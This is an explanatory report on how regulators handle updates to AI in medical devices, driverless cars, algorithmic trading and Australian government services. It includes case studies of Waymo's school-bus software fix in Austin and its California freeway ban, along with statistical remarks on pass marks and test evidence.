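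Stealing a model's weights can have the same effect as publishing them, without the model passing any gate. If someone steals the weights during training, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even though it hasn't finished testing it. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying pretraining, because someone can steal the new weights once they exist.

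## What do regulators require when AI in medicine, vehicles or trading is changed?

The parcel company can change its assistant without asking a regulator, and the gates at AI developers are mostly voluntary. The law is stricter about AI that helps examine patients, drives cars or trades shares. Even there, regulators usually approve the product once, or approve the maker's plan for changing it, and leave the maker to check later versions. They seldom review each update before it goes live.

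The table shows the position in December 2026. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are law but don't apply yet.

| Rules | Changes that need fresh approval | Are stages required? | Who checks a change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical AI | Significant changes outside an approved plan | Only if the plan includes them | The maker | The maker or the regulator |
| EU high-risk AI | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and new purposes | No | The maker, sometimes with an outside body | The maker or national authorities |
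| California driverless cars | New areas, road types, hours or models, but not software updates alone | Yes, before the first deployment | The company | The company or the state |
| UN rules on vehicle software | Updates that affect approved features | No | The carmaker and the approval authority | The carmaker or the authority |
| EU trading algorithms | None from a regulator | No, but firms must set limits first | The firm | The firm, its exchange or the regulator |
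| Australian government AI | None | Recommended | The agency that runs it | The same agency |

### Approving a medical update before it exists

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it significantly. A review can take months, which poorly suits software that engineers retrain several times a year. Since a 2022 change in the law, makers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan. *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that the maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without separate authorisation for each one. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

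According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that tells nurses and other non-specialists how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA's rules for this type of software require a protocol for future changes, with measures and pass marks for testing them.

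Suppose the maker of such software wants to retrain it on more patients and make it work with new probes. The first part of the plan describes both changes. The second explains where the new pictures will come from, how engineers will keep test cases out of the training data, and what counts as a pass, such as usable pictures in at least 190 of 200 test scans. It also covers how hospitals will get the update. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of both together, because training on pictures from new probes might make the software worse with the old probes.

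If a retrained version passes, the maker can send it to hospitals without a new application. But the maker has to go back to the FDA if it also wants the software to diagnose heart failure, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

The FDA approves the plan before any of the updates exist, so the pass mark matters a lot. If the pass mark is 190 usable pictures from 200 scans, a version that gets usable pictures only 92 percent of the time has about a 7 percent chance of passing. If the maker tests five such versions, each on 200 new scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 30 percent. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or raises the pass mark after each failure.

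### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) separates planned from unplanned changes in a similar way. A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before selling the system. The system needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or gives it a new purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider decided on in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

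Under these rules, the planned retraining of the heart software would not need a new assessment. An unplanned change to a button's colour would not need one either, because it would not affect compliance. Unplanned retraining that made the software less accurate for some patients probably would need one.

The FDA always reviews the plan. Under the EU AI Act, many providers assess their own systems, but an outside body must take part in assessing most medical AI. The Act doesn't require a canary release or any other staged release.

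The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, those laws still govern changes to medical AI in Europe.

### California's permits for driverless cars

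California requires a company to test its vehicles in stages before it can offer a driverless service. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the rules adopted in April 2026. A company first tests its vehicles on public roads with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit. It must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* adds an earlier stage, in which the company tests the vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use. The company can't charge passengers during testing. Robotaxi firms also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change,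 according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The mileage requirement proves little about serious crashes. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case to judge the risk of a fatal crash.

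California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires new approval for seven kinds of change after a self-driving vehicle is deployed. These include adding new areas, road types, hours or vehicle models, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. A light vehicle normally needs another 25,000 test miles for such a change. Software updates aren't on the list, even if they change how the vehicle behaves at every junction.

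The rules encourage quick updates. A company must promise to make the updates that safety requires, and it can't let a customer-owned car drive itself on public roads until the car has every such update the company has released. The company could still offer an update to one group of cars at a time, but the rules don't require this.

The DMV can, however, step in afterwards by limiting the number of cars, the roads they use, or the hours and weather in which they drive, or by making the company put test drivers back in them. It can do this immediately if the cars are an imminent hazard. The company gets the limits lifted by submitting data showing it has fixed the problem.

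UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and other countries apply, sets rules for vehicle software updates. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the system it uses to manage updates. It must record which software each type of car has and work out whether an update affects any feature that authorities have approved, such as braking. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval. If an update fails halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not help if an update installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. The United States does not use the UN system, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

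### Waymo's school-bus fix in Austin

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, released a software fix in Austin, Texas, that an outsider was able to check. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo recalled the software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025).

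FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* (2025) reports that the Austin school district reviewed footage from its buses after a similar incident in Atlanta. Waymo assured the district in a letter on 5 November that it had updated the software. The district replied that it had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

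Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that on 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

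Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, but this did not bring a new fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, states that every affected car already had the new software. The district counted 20 passes by early December, at least three of them after 17 November, when Waymo finished updating its cars, according to The Washington Times (2025). It counted 24 by mid-January, as Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports, though Education Week (2026) gives 23. These running totals suggest roughly the following:

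| Period | Software | Illegal passes |
|---|---|---|
| August to 4 November 2025 | Before the fix | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November | Fix reaching the cars | Up to 3 |
| 18 November to 10 December | Fix on every car | At least 3 |
| 11 December to mid-January 2026 | Same fix, after the recall | 3 or 4 |

The district recorded about 1.3 passes a week in the first period, which had about 11 school weeks. After every car had the fix, the district recorded at least six in about five school weeks, nearly the same rate. More Waymo cars may have been on the road by then, and the numbers are too small for a precise comparison. But if the fix had prevented 90 percent of passes, we would expect fewer than one in those five weeks.

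One of the later passes also involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. To prevent this kind of mistake, Waymo has to test the software and the assistants together.

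In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. But in the district's figures up to mid-January, at most ten of the 24 passes came after 5 November. NHTSA is probably counting later incidents or ones in other cities.

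Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. At the old rate, the district would have recorded about 25 passes in the roughly 20 school weeks since then, so if the district was still checking its footage, the cars have almost certainly improved. We can't tell from this which change made the difference.

The district had better evidence than anyone about whether the fix worked, but it had no power to keep the cars off the road because Texas leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state. An email in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that NHTSA asked Waymo in November 2025 whether it had stopped operating at school times. NHTSA's investigation of the fix came almost a year later.

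A regulator could have set a simple gate of three school weeks without a pass. At 1.3 passes a week, the chance of that is only about 2 percent, so it would have been good evidence of improvement. Waymo could have collected that evidence without endangering children by putting test drivers in the cars during school hours.

### The same pattern on California's freeways

In May 2026, Waymo stopped taking passengers on freeways because its cars had been entering construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

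On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states.

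Waymo had paused, applied a fix and resumed within about two months, but the problem came back. A company can limit the risk of this by returning to a few freeways first and adding others only after its cars have driven safely through a set number of construction zones. In California, unlike in Austin, a regulator could act within days of the new incidents. The ban did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

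### Trading limits and the off switch

Trading firms in the EU can change their algorithms without asking a regulator. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person chosen by the firm's senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must test each one away from the live market and check that it works with the exchange's systems. It must also record when it made each material change, what the change was, and who made and approved it. Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

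Before deploying a trading algorithm, the firm has to set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of trading venues it can use. A firm could start with one company's shares on one exchange and raise the limits as results come in, as in a canary release. But the regulation doesn't set the size of the limits or require the firm to raise them in steps.

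The firm must also have a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. This doesn't reverse completed trades, so the limits matter even when staff react quickly. Knight Capital made about 1,500 trades a second during its failure in 2012, and a limit of 100,000 trades would have stopped it in just over a minute. A US rule already required brokers to have controls on their orders, but Knight's were inadequate, and nobody found this out until after it had lost the money.

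Such controls partly contained a more recent error. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators later fined the bank almost £62 million. This was a typing error, but the same kinds of control have to contain errors caused by software changes.

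### Australia's standard for government AI

Australia's advice to its government agencies comes closest to the staged releases that software firms use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* recommends that agencies plan the rollout and rollback of an AI system and protect data from corruption. It also recommends moving traffic gradually between the old and new versions, and checking that the new one is running properly before sending it requests.

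Agencies should also decide in advance which critical failures will trigger an automatic return to the last stable version. For other failures, a person should analyse the problem and decide what to do. This division is sensible because a program can recognise a crash but not a badly worded letter about someone's pension. However, the standard doesn't specify how much traffic should move to the new version at a time, how long to wait, or how bad a result should trigger a rollback. Two agencies could both follow the standard even if one first released a change to 1 percent of its users for a month and the other to half its users for ten minutes.

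### Do these rules reduce harm?

The effect of these rules is hard to judge. A fair test would compare similar products under different rules, but companies choose where to launch and may take their most reliable software to the places with the fewest restrictions.

Crash figures don't settle the question either. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. This would happen if, for example, the cars drove four times as far and crashed 25 percent less often per mile. Waymo claims its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, we don't know how much of the difference is due to California's permits, since Waymo has its own reasons to avoid crashes. A low average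 crash rate can also hide a dangerous fault in a rare situation, such as when a car encounters a stopped school bus.

One objection to requiring approval is that it slows repairs. If a fault in a medical device harms two patients a month and a regulator takes five months to review the fix, the fault harms ten patients during the review. The review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that on average. The FDA's plans shorten this delay for changes the maker can foresee, but a maker can't plan for a fault it doesn't know about. California avoids the delay by leaving software updates off its list of changes that need approval. Waymo could therefore update its whole fleet in 12 days, but no regulator checked beforehand whether the fix worked.

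Requiring more test miles for each update would not have solved this, because a hundred test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 25,000 miles in less than three days and might meet very few school buses. Waymo tested its cars with the Austin district's buses in December 2025. A regulator could require such a test before a fix goes out and count stops instead of miles. With about 95 percent confidence, 150 correct stops in a row would rule out a failure rate above 2 percent in similar conditions.

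Another objection is that regulators approve plans instead of results. This is largely true of the FDA's plans and of safety cases, which describe what a company intends to do and why it should be safe. California's freeway ban depends more on results. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. But the DMV did not specify in its announcement how many construction zones the cars must first handle correctly. Even if they handled 300 in a row correctly, their failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 1,000 construction zones a week could drive into ten of them.
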